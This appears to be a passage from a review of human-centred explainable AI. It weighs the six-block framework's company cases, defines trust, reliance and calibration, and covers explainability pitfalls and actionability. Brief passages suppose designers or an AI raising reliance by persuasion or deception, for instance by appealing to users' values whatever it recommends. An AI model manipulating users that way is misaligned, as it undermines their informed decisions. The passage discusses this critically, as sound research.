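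The company then put notes on colleagues' past decisions beside Atlas's explanations. Each note gave the colleague's years of experience, the decision, its outcome, the date and the reason. The company also displayed information about the dataset, including its last update. Analysts led an education campaign that reformed policies and training, and the new training covered the liability contract. Engagement was 93% within a month of deployment and averaged 94% over the next four months.

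The vendor contract is better evidence for the framework than Julie's story, which almost any competent interviewer would have heard because it was notorious among the analysts. The analysts complained about being blamed, and a team that interviewed only them might have recommended a kinder manager or a clearer chart. Because the researchers also asked about the model and took the answer to the leadership, they reached someone who could change the contract. The framework is supposed to produce this sequence. It is unclear how much the contract protects an individual analyst, though, because an agreement between a company and its vendor does not by itself stop the company from firing someone.

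### What 23 members of staff thought of the process

Ehsan and colleagues held their two-day workshop at SecureCorp to learn whether staff found the framework useful. The 23 participants liked much of it. An XAI engineer said they had previously equated explainability with algorithmic transparency. Others said the process had revealed blind spots and improved relations between departments. A vice-president was grateful that the researchers had reused existing documents instead of bringing "yet another new checklist".

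Participants had two main complaints. The first was that it was unclear who owned each block. They thought the company could reduce this uncertainty by letting several teams share a block and having leaders step in when teams disagreed. The second was that it was hard to get everyone's support early on. Data scientists and developers did not at first see why anyone else should take part in discussions of the model. Participants proposed starting with a meeting of all the team leads to explain what each team would gain.

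The workshop participants included engineers, data scientists, designers, product managers, executives, and staff from compliance, responsible AI and human resources, but no security analysts. The workshop therefore shows that the people who would run such a process appreciated it, which matters for adoption, but not whether the analysts thought it had addressed their problem. For that, the paper relies on the researchers' own interviews and surveys after deployment. The researchers who created the framework also ran the workshop and interpreted the recordings, and participants may have been reluctant to disappoint them. The participants' complaints are therefore perhaps the most credible part of their feedback.

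### What "engagement" leaves out

The paper never defines engagement. In the Kuro case it seems to mean the share of sellers who used the tool, but the paper doesn't specify how often a seller had to use it or whether looking at a recommendation was enough. It doesn't give the number of sellers or analysts either. At SalesCorp the measure may have been partly circular. A seller had to consult Kuro before writing about one of its recommendations in the spreadsheet, so asking sellers to fill in the sheet could have raised engagement even if nobody read the sheet.

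Even a clearer definition of engagement would not show whether people made better decisions. Suppose Atlas makes 1,000 recommendations and is wrong about 80 of them, in line with its 92% accuracy. If analysts follow every one, they make 80 mistakes. If they would have made 200 without Atlas, higher engagement is a large improvement. If they would have made 40, higher engagement doubles their mistakes, despite the $10 million the company spent. Analysts who can tell which recommendations are wrong will do better than Atlas, but an engagement figure doesn't distinguish them from analysts who accept everything. The paper says that the notes "appropriately calibrated" analysts' trust, but it gives no measure of appropriate reliance to support this.

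How much people like a system is a poor substitute for such a measure. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a critique of the whole field, cites an experiment in which participants faced with incorrect AI predictions performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. That experiment concerned explanations of models, and notes from colleagues may have a different effect. But it is a good reason not to infer that analysts made better decisions because they felt more confident.

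Ehsan and Riedl later named actionability as the metric for success, a more demanding standard than engagement. An analyst who accepts a recommendation because nine colleagues accepted similar ones is fully engaged but may not have taken an informed action.

SecureCorp's notes recorded whether each past decision had neutralised the threat. After five months, the company should therefore have had outcomes to compare with the recommendations, but the paper reports no such comparison.

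### Which change raised the figures

SecureCorp's rise in engagement from 2% to 94% is too large to be noise, and it lasted longer than a week or two of curiosity would explain. But the company changed several things at once, and each could have raised engagement without the others, so it is hard to tell which caused the rise.

| Change at SecureCorp | How it might have raised engagement alone |
|---|---|
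| Notes on colleagues' past decisions | Analysts no longer felt that they were deciding alone |
| New vendor liability terms | Analysts had less to fear from a mistake |
| Information about the data and its updates | Analysts knew better when to doubt a recommendation |
| Training and a campaign led by analysts | Colleagues encouraged use, and staff knew that leaders wanted it |

The study had no control group of comparable analysts who kept using the old version of Atlas. The company could have introduced the changes one at a time, or to one team before another, and compared the results. *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* (2024) similarly recommends assessing whether an explanation is technically correct separately from whether its delivery works for people. However, analysts who were afraid of losing their jobs might have objected to waiting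 several months for better liability terms so that the study could be better controlled.

The Kuro figures are a little easier to interpret. The spreadsheet was a single inexpensive, visible change, and engagement rose from 10% to 42% soon afterwards. This is fairly good evidence that sellers valued their colleagues' notes, especially since they had to leave their usual software to read them. It is weaker evidence for the framework, because sellers had told the researchers what they wanted, and the researchers could have acted on that without the framework's six blocks.

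The researchers' presence is another possible cause. They interviewed staff, ran the workshops, helped design the changes and then monitored the results, at companies whose leaders badly wanted a return on their investment. Months of attention from outsiders who take complaints seriously might make staff think better of almost any tool. Participatory research depends on this kind of involvement, and the researchers could hardly have learned about Julie without it. But a company that downloads the framework and works through it alone should not expect to reach 94%.

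### Rival explanations from other security teams

Studies of other security teams support the view that a technical explanation is often not enough, but they suggest different reasons. *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations* (Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues, 2022) reports on a tool that showed 11 analysts which features had led a model to classify a file as malicious. The researchers compared system logs from before and after the tool was introduced. Analysts seldom used it, and it did not improve the accuracy of their decisions. One likely reason was that the main incident system showed the model's classification but not the explanation. This study also lacked a control group, but its logs recorded whether analysts opened the explanation and whether they escalated the alert. Similar records at SecureCorp would have answered many of the questions about Atlas.

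Comprehension is another possible factor. In *More Questions than Answers?* (2024), a preliminary case study of source code classification, people with little AI expertise could not make good use of standard feature-importance outputs. Analysts in the study needed simpler explanations that interrupted their work less. The seller who asked what Kuro's confidence score referred to may have had partly the same problem.

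Two more recent projects achieved sustained use with tools based on large language models, and neither used the six-block framework. Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues (2026), in *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations*, placed two doctoral researchers in a company's security team for six months. One of their tools wrote database queries. Analysts disliked the first version, which relied mostly on a vendor's examples and could not accept details of the alert. The researchers added examples from the analysts' own work and a separate box for log data, and analysts used the tool more. But the analysts contributed their examples only after management told them to, so here too it is hard to separate the effect of a better design from that of management's support.

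For *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) spent 14 months in a university's security centre, where most analysts were students. Their AI companion gathered evidence about an alert and drafted a report. During the last four months, other analysts could choose to use it, and when they did, they reused its output in the report that closed the ticket in over 90% of cases. Reuse is a clearer measure than engagement, but this figure covers only tickets for which an analyst had chosen the companion, so it isn't comparable with the 94% at SecureCorp. Banstola and colleagues attribute the result mainly to verifiability, because the companion set out its evidence in the form analysts would have produced by hand. They say controlled experiments were not feasible.

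Atlas's analysts might also have responded to better evidence of this kind, though it would not have dealt with their fear of dismissal. That fear also exists outside SecureCorp. *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a software company that still lacked clear rules a year after adopting AI. Its staff had to verify opaque outputs and judge the liability for themselves, which made them anxious about accountability.

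The wish to hear from colleagues also appears elsewhere. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues asked psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI system's grading of student tests. The participants wanted clear responsibilities and contact with others doing the same job. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) describes a company in which data analysts help service technicians understand why an AI system flagged an unusual reading. These findings make the diagnosis at SalesCorp and SecureCorp more believable, but neither study tested whether the six blocks are a good way to reach it.

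### The authors' defence and the missing tests

Ehsan and colleagues present the framework as a first step. They expect it to have "broad transferability but not blanket generalizability", and they invite critique from other researchers and applications in more fields, including settings where developers and users work for different organisations. They defend it against demands for firmer guidance mainly by saying that it is meant to generate inquiry, not prescribe a result. A start-up and a multinational might visit the blocks in different orders and reach different solutions, which the researchers see as an advantage.

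This is a weaker answer to doubts about the evidence. A method for finding problems can still find fewer than one that takes less effort, and Ehsan and colleagues themselves cite the rise in engagement as support for the framework's usefulness.

There seem to be few independent tests, if any. Since 2023, researchers outside the original team appear to have published no study that applies all six blocks to a new deployment or compares them with another method. Related work has mostly taken other approaches. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) uses Ackerman's gap to interpret problems with clinical decision tools but does not apply the blocks. Rinta-Kahila et al. (2025), in *Closing the Gaps on Inscrutability*, studied three AI projects using a different gap model, published in 2009. Dhar and colleagues proposed three questions of their own. The lack of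 follow-up is common in this area. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) recommends that researchers move beyond one-off interviews and workshops and check whether earlier insights led to lasting changes in practice.

Researchers could test directly, without much difficulty, whether the six blocks help a team find something like the vendor contract when the blocks' inventors are not present. They could give several teams the same neglected tool and the same access to staff. Some teams would use the blocks, some the XAI Question Bank, and some only open interviews. Independent judges who did not know which method each team had used would then count the real obstacles each team had found. The test would take weeks instead of the year and a half at SecureCorp.

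## Trust: where it breaks down and how to tell

The engagement figures from SecureCorp don't show whether analysts followed Atlas's good recommendations and rejected its bad ones, which a team needs to know before it tries to raise trust further. Teams using the six-block framework ask where trust breaks down, but people use "trust" to mean an attitude, a behaviour or sometimes a quality of the system, and any of these can be present without the others.

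### Trust, trustworthiness, reliance and calibration

Lee and See (2004) define trust as a person's attitude that an agent will help them achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) calls this the most commonly accepted definition. Vulnerability matters because a seller who would lose nothing if Kuro's price were wrong has no need to trust it.

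Trustworthiness is the system's ability to help, whatever anyone thinks of it. Reliance is what the user does, such as adopting a diagnosis that the AI recommends. Trust is calibrated when it matches trustworthiness. A user's trust can therefore become miscalibrated even if the user doesn't change, for example if an update makes the system worse and nobody tells the user.

In 2021, Jacovi and colleagues added that people trust an AI to do something in particular. *The Value of Measuring Trust in AI* (Benk, Tolmeijer and colleagues, 2022) summarises this "contractual trust" as the belief that an AI will keep to a contract, meaning that it will maintain a functionality that matters in a given context. A nurse might be right to trust a triage score to rank most patients but wrong to trust it for those who need an interpreter. To check calibration, a researcher has to choose the contracts, then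 measure how well the system keeps each one and how much users trust it to do so. According to Benk and colleagues, researchers had managed this only for simple contracts, such as an accuracy figure stated by the developers.

The six-block framework in effect treats trust as how much users rely on the AI. In the company cases, the main evidence that trust improved is that more people used the tools. This conflates an attitude, trust, with a behaviour, reliance. The junior sellers who found Kuro "godlike" trusted it a great deal but hardly used it. People may also have to rely on a system they don't trust much, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*.

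Attitude still predicts behaviour to some extent. In an experiment reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' questionnaire answers about trusting and relying on an AI correlated moderately with how often they followed its advice (r = 0.425), accounting for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Srinivasan and Thomason found correlations between 0.80 and 0.95, but they first grouped decisions by the user's trust score and averaged the behaviour within each group. Averaging removes most of the differences between individuals, so the higher figures don't show that a survey can predict what a particular user will do.

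### Four kinds of breakdown

Srinivasan and Thomason found that doctors can trust an AI too much or too little. They gave doctors a series of 30 invented patients. For each patient, the doctor chose a diagnosis, saw a simulated AI's diagnosis, made a final choice, learned the right answer, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The researchers then looked at the cases in which the doctor and the AI initially disagreed. Doctors with high trust accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. Doctors with low trust rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% when their trust was higher. The researchers did not assign trust levels at random, so some of the difference may reflect which doctors tended to report high or low trust.

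People can also trust the wrong part of a system. In the invented triage case, a nurse might accept a low score because the explanation beside it lists a normal blood pressure, even though the software filled in that value itself. The nurse may have a sensible opinion of the model's general accuracy but mistakenly treat the explanation as independent evidence about the patient.

Finally, staff may distrust the institution that imposed the tool. The sellers who regarded SalesCorp's technical staff as "invaders" doubted the company's reasons for wanting Kuro, and a better explanation of Kuro's prices would not have resolved those doubts. One common questionnaire, Trust in Automation, covers users' perceptions of the developers' intentions as well as the system's reliability and predictability. A team that averages the answers into one score could miss that staff think the tool works well but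 distrust the people behind it.

### Two measures of appropriate reliance

Counting how often people follow an AI cannot separate these breakdowns, since following is good only when the AI is right. In 2023, Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures that look only at cases where the AI and the user start with different answers and one of them is right. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces the definitions:

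- **Relative AI reliance:** of the cases in which the user was first wrong and the AI was right, the share in which the user switches to the right answer.
- **Relative self-reliance:** of the cases in which the user was first right and the AI was wrong, the share in which the user keeps the right answer.

Suppose a user makes 100 yes-or-no decisions, each time answering alone before seeing the AI's answer. The AI is right in 80 of them.

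| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| User first right | 50 | 15 |
| User first wrong | 30 | 5 |

Alone, the user gets 65 right. The two disagree in 45 cases, namely the 30 in which the AI is right and the 15 in which the user is. Now suppose the company adds an explanation to the AI's answers, with these results:

| Measure | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Switches to the AI when it is right | 24 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
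| Relative AI reliance | 80% | 90% |
| Holds firm when the AI is wrong | 6 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Relative self-reliance | 40% | 20% |
| Follows the AI in a disagreement | 33 of 45 | 39 of 45 |
| Correct final decisions | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |

Without the explanation, the 80 correct decisions consist of 50 in which the user and the AI were both right from the start, 24 good switches and 6 good refusals. With the explanation, there are 27 good switches and 3 good refusals, so the total is still 80. The explanation led the user to follow the AI more often but did not improve accuracy, though a company that tracked engagement would probably consider it a success. The AI alone would also have got 80 right. Had the user made the original 24 good switches and 12 of the 15 possible good refusals, the total would have been 86.

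Relative self-reliance fell by 20 percentage points and relative AI reliance rose by only 10, but accuracy stayed the same because the user had twice as many chances to correctly switch to the AI's answer as to correctly keep their own. A team therefore shouldn't simply average the two measures. It should also consider how much harm each kind of mistake does. With the explanation, the user wrongly follows the AI in 12 cases instead of 9 and wrongly ignores it in 3 instead of 6. If the AI recommends closing firewall ports, wrongly following it may cut off a client, and wrongly ignoring it may leave a way in for an attacker, so the harm can differ greatly even when accuracy is the same.

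The measures leave out the five cases in which both the user and the AI were wrong, so an explanation that exposed a shared mistake would get no credit. They also require the user to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. Few workplaces ask for this, and it may itself make people think harder. The measures also require someone to find out the right answer afterwards.

Researchers have not settled on these measures either. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance from people's behavior. Ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach. Another ten used an older method, which counts how often people ended up following wrong advice or rejecting right advice, whatever they had thought at first. By that method, the user in the example follows wrong advice in 14 of 20 cases before the explanation, because the five shared mistakes also count. The other two examined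 whether the technology's influence on people was beneficial or harmful. Results are therefore hard to compare across the three groups.

Used together with interviews, the two measures can help a team work out which breakdown it has. The following signs are a rough guide, which nobody seems to have tested:

| Breakdown | What the team would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Too much trust | High relative AI reliance, low relative self-reliance |
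| Too little trust | Low relative AI reliance, high relative self-reliance |
| Trust in the wrong part | Reliance that changes with the wording or layout of the output but not with its accuracy |
| Distrust of the institution | Good scores on both measures in a trial without consequences, and little use at work |

### Experiments on explanations and reliance

Early studies often found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its recommendations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that this had happened only where the AI alone was more accurate than both the person and the human-AI team. There, anything that persuades people to agree with the AI will raise their accuracy, even if it doesn't help them understand the recommendation. So they ran studies on three datasets with an AI about as accurate as the participants. People working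 with the AI were more accurate than either alone, but explanations did not increase accuracy further. Explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct.

Later experiments have mostly agreed. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports results similar to the worked example. Explanations that included similar past examples raised relative AI reliance by 0.3% to 32.9% compared with explanations based only on features, but lowered relative self-reliance by 1.0% to 24.6% compared with no explanation. The ranges are wide, so the direction of these effects is better established than their size. A meta-analysis cited in *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) found no significant difference in how well people made decisions with and without explanations. This could be because explanations lead people to accept both more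 good advice and more bad advice, and the two effects roughly cancel out.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Participants received either one combined recommendation or advice broken down into parts, with or without a plain-language explanation. Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points for combined advice and 3.8 points for advice in parts. But when the AI was wrong, participants overruled it in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. Explanations increased agreement with the AI by a similar amount whether it was right or wrong, and more agreement raises the overall score if the AI is usually right. The researchers therefore warn against concluding that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

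This pattern makes sense because most explanations give reasons to accept the system's answer, even when the answer is wrong. A possible remedy is to tell users when the model is likely to be wrong. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 272 people who judged whether Californians earned more than $80,000 a year. After ten practice cases, each participant judged 40 people for a bonus. The AI was right about 32 of the 40. The researchers also trained a second model on the AI's mistakes and used it to report how accurate the AI was for similar people.

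| What participants saw | Average share correct |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's answer | 79.0% |
| Its answer, and that it was 80% accurate | 79.6% |
| Its answer and its confidence in that answer | 82.5% |
| Its answer, its overall accuracy, and its accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people working without the AI, answering between one and two more questions correctly out of 40. Behzad and colleagues recruited the group without an AI separately, so comparisons with it are less reliable than those between the other groups. Telling people about the model's strengths and weaknesses was not significantly better than showing them its confidence, which is much simpler.

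The AI's eight mistakes are more informative. The researchers chose four with appropriately low confidence and accuracy figures and four with misleadingly high ones. Participants who saw either figure followed fewer of the mistakes with low figures, and more of those with high figures, than people who saw only the AI's answer. They had learned to rely on the figure, so it helped them only when it was accurate. For a company, showing an inaccurate confidence score may therefore do more harm than showing none.

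Another approach is to vary the explanation according to how much the user trusts the AI. After the study of doctors' trust, Srinivasan and Thomason ran further experiments with doctors and with laypeople answering science questions, usually with 30 laypeople or 20 doctors in each condition. When a user's trust was 4 or lower, the AI gave reasons for its answer, which reduced wrongful rejection by 13–31%. When trust was above 8, it gave reasons why the answer might be wrong, which reduced wrongful acceptance by 10–23%. Always showing supporting reasons worked less well and made doctors' final decisions less accurate.

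These are among the better results for explanations, but they depend on conditions that are rare at work. Participants rated their trust after every case and learned the right answer immediately. The researchers could not infer trust accurately enough from behaviour alone. A simpler measure, making users with high trust wait ten seconds before deciding, also reduced wrongful acceptance.

Most of this research has involved people with little at stake. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used laypeople or crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI. Explanations might work better for specialists who can check the stated reasons against their own knowledge, but they might also work worse, because specialists like the SecureCorp analysts have strong reasons to think about blame as well as accuracy.

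### Transparency and trust in surveys and experiments

Explanations are one form of transparency, and many researchers expect transparency to improve trust. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) found that about 52% of the articles it covered tried to achieve appropriate trust by making systems more transparent. Whether the evidence supports this expectation depends a good deal on how researchers collected it.

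In the 2026 version of *Atlas of Human-AI Interaction*, Archiwaranguprok, Poonsiriwong and colleagues used language models to extract 308,802 findings from 31,741 papers and link them in a searchable knowledge graph. The most common relationship in the graph was the effect of transparency on trust, with 121 findings from 116 papers.

| Type of study | Trust rose | Trust fell | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|
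| Uncontrolled observation | 94 | 7 | 2 |
| Controlled experiment | 8 | 0 | 6 |

Transparency increased trust in 91% of the uncontrolled findings and 57% of the controlled ones. One likely reason is that many uncontrolled studies are surveys in which the same people rate both a system's transparency and their trust in it. People who like a system may rate it highly on both, even if neither affects the other. Experiments that change only the transparency avoid this problem.

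Fourteen controlled findings are too few to settle the matter, and Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say the counts do not estimate an overall effect. The network covers only open-access papers, some of which contributed several findings, and the language models may have misread some papers. But the contrast is a good reason to check a study's method before citing its result as proof that transparency builds trust.

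More trust is not necessarily better. One experiment in the network, by Ha and colleagues, compared four levels of transparency in a tool that suggested what to look at in a set of data. Transparency did not significantly change participants' reported trust. They still used more suggestions in a harder task, where the suggestions were less accurate, and a survey of trust alone would not have detected this.

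### Explainability pitfalls

Ehsan and Riedl (2021) introduced the term "explainability pitfalls" for unanticipated harms from explanations that were not meant to manipulate users. Examples include misplaced trust, a mistaken view of what the AI can do, and excessive reliance on one form of explanation. The paper distinguishes pitfalls from dark patterns, which are interfaces that designers deliberately build to trick people.

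The idea came from a study in which Ehsan and other colleagues examined how a background in AI affects the way people interpret explanations. Participants watched videos of three robots crossing a field of rolling boulders and flowing lava to fetch food for stranded space explorers. The robots behaved identically. One described its actions in words and gave reasons, another described them without giving reasons, and the third only displayed numbers. These were Q-values, a learning system's estimates of how useful each available action is in the current situation. They don't show why one action is better than another, and participants didn't know what the numbers were or which action each one referred to.

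People with and without a background in AI placed unwarranted faith in the numbers, but for different reasons. Those with a background associated mathematics with logical thinking. They rated this robot the hardest to understand but also thought it more intelligent, and many expected to be able to use the numbers later, for example to diagnose a fault. Those without a background took the numbers' obscurity as a sign of intelligence. Participants only watched videos, so the study provides evidence about trust but not reliance. It still shows that expertise does not reliably protect people from misplaced trust, which matters for companies that assume their engineers will notice a meaningless explanation.

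People's preferences among explanations can also mislead in other ways. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) separated agreement with an AI's advice from agreement with its reasons. They asked 121 people about their values and then presented eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a close friend's birthday or prepare for a presentation at work. Three AI advisers replied to each dilemma. One recommended the option the participant's values favoured, but for reasons based on a competing value. Another gave reasons based on the participant's values but recommended the opposite option. The third matched the participant's values in both its advice and its reasons.

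Participants most often said they would consult the adviser whose reasons matched their own but whose recommendation was the opposite (40% of choices). This preference weakened when they considered using the advisers for new tasks. The share who wanted no adviser rose from 12% for a consultation to 38% for letting the AI act on their behalf. The dilemmas had no correct answers, and participants said which adviser they would choose without having to follow its advice, so these figures don't measure appropriate reliance. Choosing an adviser who disagrees can also be sensible. But the result suggests that an AI could attract users by appealing to their values, whatever it recommended. A salesperson could exploit this effect, and a well-meaning designer could produce it by accident.

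Ehsan and Riedl proposed precautions at three levels. Researchers should study explanations with different kinds of users, since pitfalls usually become visible only once people respond to the explanations. Designers should encourage reflection rather than acceptance, for example by asking users what would happen if an input changed, or by showing them a system's gaps and limitations. Organisations should train both designers and users to recognise pitfalls. Ehsan and Riedl also argued that good intentions do not excuse designers, who can test for these effects before release.

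The experiments on delays and counter-arguments give some support to the advice about reflection, but Ehsan and Riedl did not test their own proposals. The boundary with dark patterns is also less clear than their definition suggests. If a company learns that unexplained numbers raise trust and keeps them on the screen because sales have improved, the effect is no longer unintended. Srinivasan and Thomason showed distrustful users a message saying the AI was thinking when it was not. They did so openly as an experiment, and it did not help, but a company that adopted the idea would be deceiving its users to improve their reliance.

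### Should trust be a goal at all?

Benk and colleagues argue that designers gain little from a trust score. If users rate one version of a system 5 out of 7 and another 6, nobody can say what the extra point means or what to change. The same score may also mean different things in different settings, because trusting a self-driving car to arrive on time is a smaller matter than trusting it with a passenger's life. They suggest that researchers could measure trust in each interaction between people and the AI across a whole organisation, then combine the results. Alternatively, researchers could stop measuring trust and study things that designers can improve directly, such as whether an explanation is useful and whether users can criticise the system's output.

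The case for aiming only at appropriate reliance is that it is much harder to achieve by persuasion. Meaningless numbers can raise trust and a polished argument can raise agreement, but neither makes people better at rejecting wrong answers. A company that rewards its designers for high trust scores gives them a reason to use both. Appropriate reliance is also clearly connected to the better decisions the company wants.

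There are still good reasons to investigate trust. Staff decide whether to open a tool before they can rely on it appropriately, and that decision depends partly on their attitude to the tool and to their employer. A team can also ask people about their doubts this week, while the right answer may take months to emerge, as with a loan that could still default. And since doctors with very high or very low trust made particular kinds of mistakes, knowing how much doctors trust a tool can help a designer predict which mistakes to guard against. These are weaker reasons to maximise trust, because in each case the team needs people's trust to be justified.

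On balance, appropriate reliance is the better target wherever someone can eventually determine who was right, and interviews about trust can help explain why people fall short of it. But this leaves out decision subjects. A patient placed at the back of the queue because of her triage score neither follows the AI nor overrules it, so the two measures do not apply to her. She may still reasonably want to know whether she can trust the hospital's use of the score, and knowing how well the nurses handle it would answer only part of that question.

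## Actionability: what people need to act on an explanation

People who neither follow nor overrule an AI system may still want to act on its output. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) imagines a woman whose lender uses an algorithm to refuse her credit. The lender tells her her credit history is insufficient and her debts are high for her income. Even if this explanation describes the model correctly and she understands it, she can't check whether the lender recorded her debts accurately, test whether different figures would have changed the result, or compare her treatment with that of similar applicants. If she needs the money this month, she also can't build a longer credit history in time.

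The lender's explanation is true but barely actionable for this applicant, because she can't use it to take any informed action towards her goal. It would be more actionable for someone who could wait two years and pay off a credit card in the meantime. A developer therefore can't judge actionability from the explanation alone.

### Understanding, satisfaction and recourse

Like the refused applicant, an expert can understand an explanation without being able to act on it. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a saliency map, an image that highlights what most influenced a model. The map may correctly mark a lesion on a mammogram, but if the radiologist had already found the lesion, it doesn't help her decide what to do next.

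Satisfaction is also a poor guide to whether people can act on an explanation. *Explanations as Dialogues* (Mathur and Desai, 2026) describes a man who asks an AI travel assistant why it recommended a destination. It replies that he is travelling with a child and likes the outdoors. He is happy with this and asks nothing more, but he can't tell whether those factors affected the recommendation or the assistant came up with the explanation afterwards. In another scenario, a 72-year-old woman asks a health app why it raised a concern, and it gives accurate figures for her fatigue, blood pressure and medication. She finds them confusing and says nothing at her next appointment. Both scenarios are composites, so they illustrate the difference between satisfaction and actionability but don't show how often it matters.

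Machine-learning researchers often use "actionable" in a narrower sense, called algorithmic recourse. A recourse method searches for and recommends changes to a person's details that would produce a different decision. It might tell the applicant to pay off $3,000 of debt and reapply. Researchers must restrict the search to changes people can make, because the smallest change that reverses a decision may be to the applicant's age or race. Moshkovitz and colleagues call an explanation based on such a change faithful to the model but practically useless.

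Recourse covers only part of what people may want to do. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) points out that recourse assumes the decision was right. If a lender recorded an applicant's debts wrongly, she should not have to pay off $3,000 that she doesn't owe. Recourse is also of little use to staff. The seller Aziz needed to decide whether to offer the price on his screen. He could not change his client's costs and had no reason to want to.

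### Which information leads to which action

In *Why Don't You Do Something About It?*, Mansi and Riedl (2023) tried to connect the information in explanations with what users do in response. They selected 30 survey papers for close reading, kept those that catalogued information rather than techniques, and sorted that information into ten categories. For each category, they listed the actions a user could take.

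Mansi and Riedl divided these actions into three classes. Mental state actions are changes in what users understand or believe, such as deciding whether to keep using a system. XAI interactions take place in the interface, such as clicking a button to request more information. External actions take place outside it, such as asking another person for help. Mansi and Riedl acknowledged that people don't usually count mental state changes as actions, but included them because these changes influence the other two classes.

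Mansi and Riedl found that the literature offered people few ways to act on an explanation beyond thinking about it, with only seven distinct XAI interactions and six external actions. Almost every paper covered four categories of information: the individual case, how the model works, comparisons, and fairness. About half covered the model's performance and the conditions in which its data originated. At most two papers covered each of the remaining four categories: the model's wider implications, who was responsible for it, knowledge from outside it, and its assumptions about users. An applicant who wants to know whom to complain to would need the information about responsibility.

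*Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (Mansi, Kim and Riedl, 2026) reports interviews with nine doctors and five computer science teachers, which lasted 72 minutes on average. The doctors imagined using an AI system to choose drug doses for a hospital patient, and the teachers imagined using one to place students in courses. Each participant saw a mock screen and described aloud what they would do with it. The buttons did not work, so the researchers asked participants what they expected to happen when they pressed them.

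From 737 quotations, the researchers derived 12 categories of information and 60 actions. The table gives an example of an action for each category.

| Theme | Information participants wanted | What they might do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Model exposure | How this person's data led to the output | Compare the output with other knowledge |
| | How other inputs would change it | Change a decision |
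| Model creation | The algorithm and its accuracy | Judge the model's performance |
| | What developers assumed about users | Decide whether to use the system |
| | Where the data came from | Set expectations about the outcome |
| User environment | Guidelines, research and other trusted sources | Check the output |
| | The credentials of developers and other users | Decide how much weight to give their views |
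| | What other users did, and why | Notice further options |
| | Who else is involved in the decision | Share the reasons for a decision |
| User accountability | How to get help or give feedback, and what happens next | Report an error |
| | Consequences for the user | Prevent harm |
| | Consequences for patients, students and families | Discuss the decision with a caregiver |

Participants mentioned trusted outside sources most often. They linked information about getting help to more external actions than any other category. Only the first five rows concern the model and its development, but most explanation methods cover nothing else.

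The 60 actions comprise 30 mental state actions, 13 interactions with the system and 17 external actions, so users named many more practical responses than Mansi and Riedl had found in the literature. But the researchers counted 2,190 mentions of mental state actions, compared with 200 of interactions and 270 of external actions. One doctor, asked what they would do after learning which variables the model used, said they would trust it more, then added, "I know that's not an active verb."

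Mansi and colleagues conclude that mental actions are an important and neglected part of actionability. Their participants may have described more mental actions than other kinds partly because they were discussing a screen with no working buttons. The researchers also recorded what participants said they would do, and a doctor who says she would phone the pharmacist may not do so on a busy ward.

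The catalogue is more useful for planning a test. Developers first write down which action they expect each piece of information to support, then check whether users take it. Mansi and colleagues apply this to a tool that gives child welfare workers a risk score. Its developers might expect workers to change their minds about which cases to investigate. If interviews showed that workers mainly wanted to consult a colleague, the developers would have good reason to add colleagues' past decisions instead of refining the score.

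### Five barriers to informed action

The first starter question in the actionability block of the six-block framework is what stops users from taking informed action. The mental health project provides several answers that the two companies' usage figures could not. Ehsan and colleagues report that clinicians tried a prototype that drew insights from Facebook data volunteered by patients. Some clinicians had too many patients to review such material before each appointment. Others worried about liability if they used a tool whose workings they could not see. They could also imagine learning that a patient's symptoms were getting worse and being unable to do anything about it.

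These are different barriers, and a better explanation would not help equally with all of them.

| Barrier | Example | What a better explanation could do |
|---|---|---|
| Information | A nurse doesn't know that a triage score used an invented blood pressure value | Remove the barrier, if the system records the missing fact |
| Skill | A teacher doesn't know what "95% accuracy" means or whether it is good | Use plainer terms, though it can't replace training |
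| Time | A clinician has no time to read before an appointment | Take less time to read |
| Authority | A junior seller doesn't know how far he may depart from Kuro's price | State the limit, but not raise it |
| Fear of blame | A clinician expects to be liable for the tool's mistakes | Help her justify a decision, but not change who is liable |

A better explanation can completely remove only the information barrier, and only when the system holds the missing fact. One seller found Kuro's confidence scores meaningless, a problem of information or skill that a clearer label might have fixed. A clearer label would not have addressed the audits that followed an override, because they were not a problem of information or skill.

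Improving an explanation for one purpose can also make another barrier worse. For example, extra detail takes longer to read. A screen that lists every reason for caution may inform an analyst, but it also records that the analyst was warned, and an employer could later use that record against them. Staff who fear blame might prefer not to open the explanation, as the nurses in the invented triage case did.

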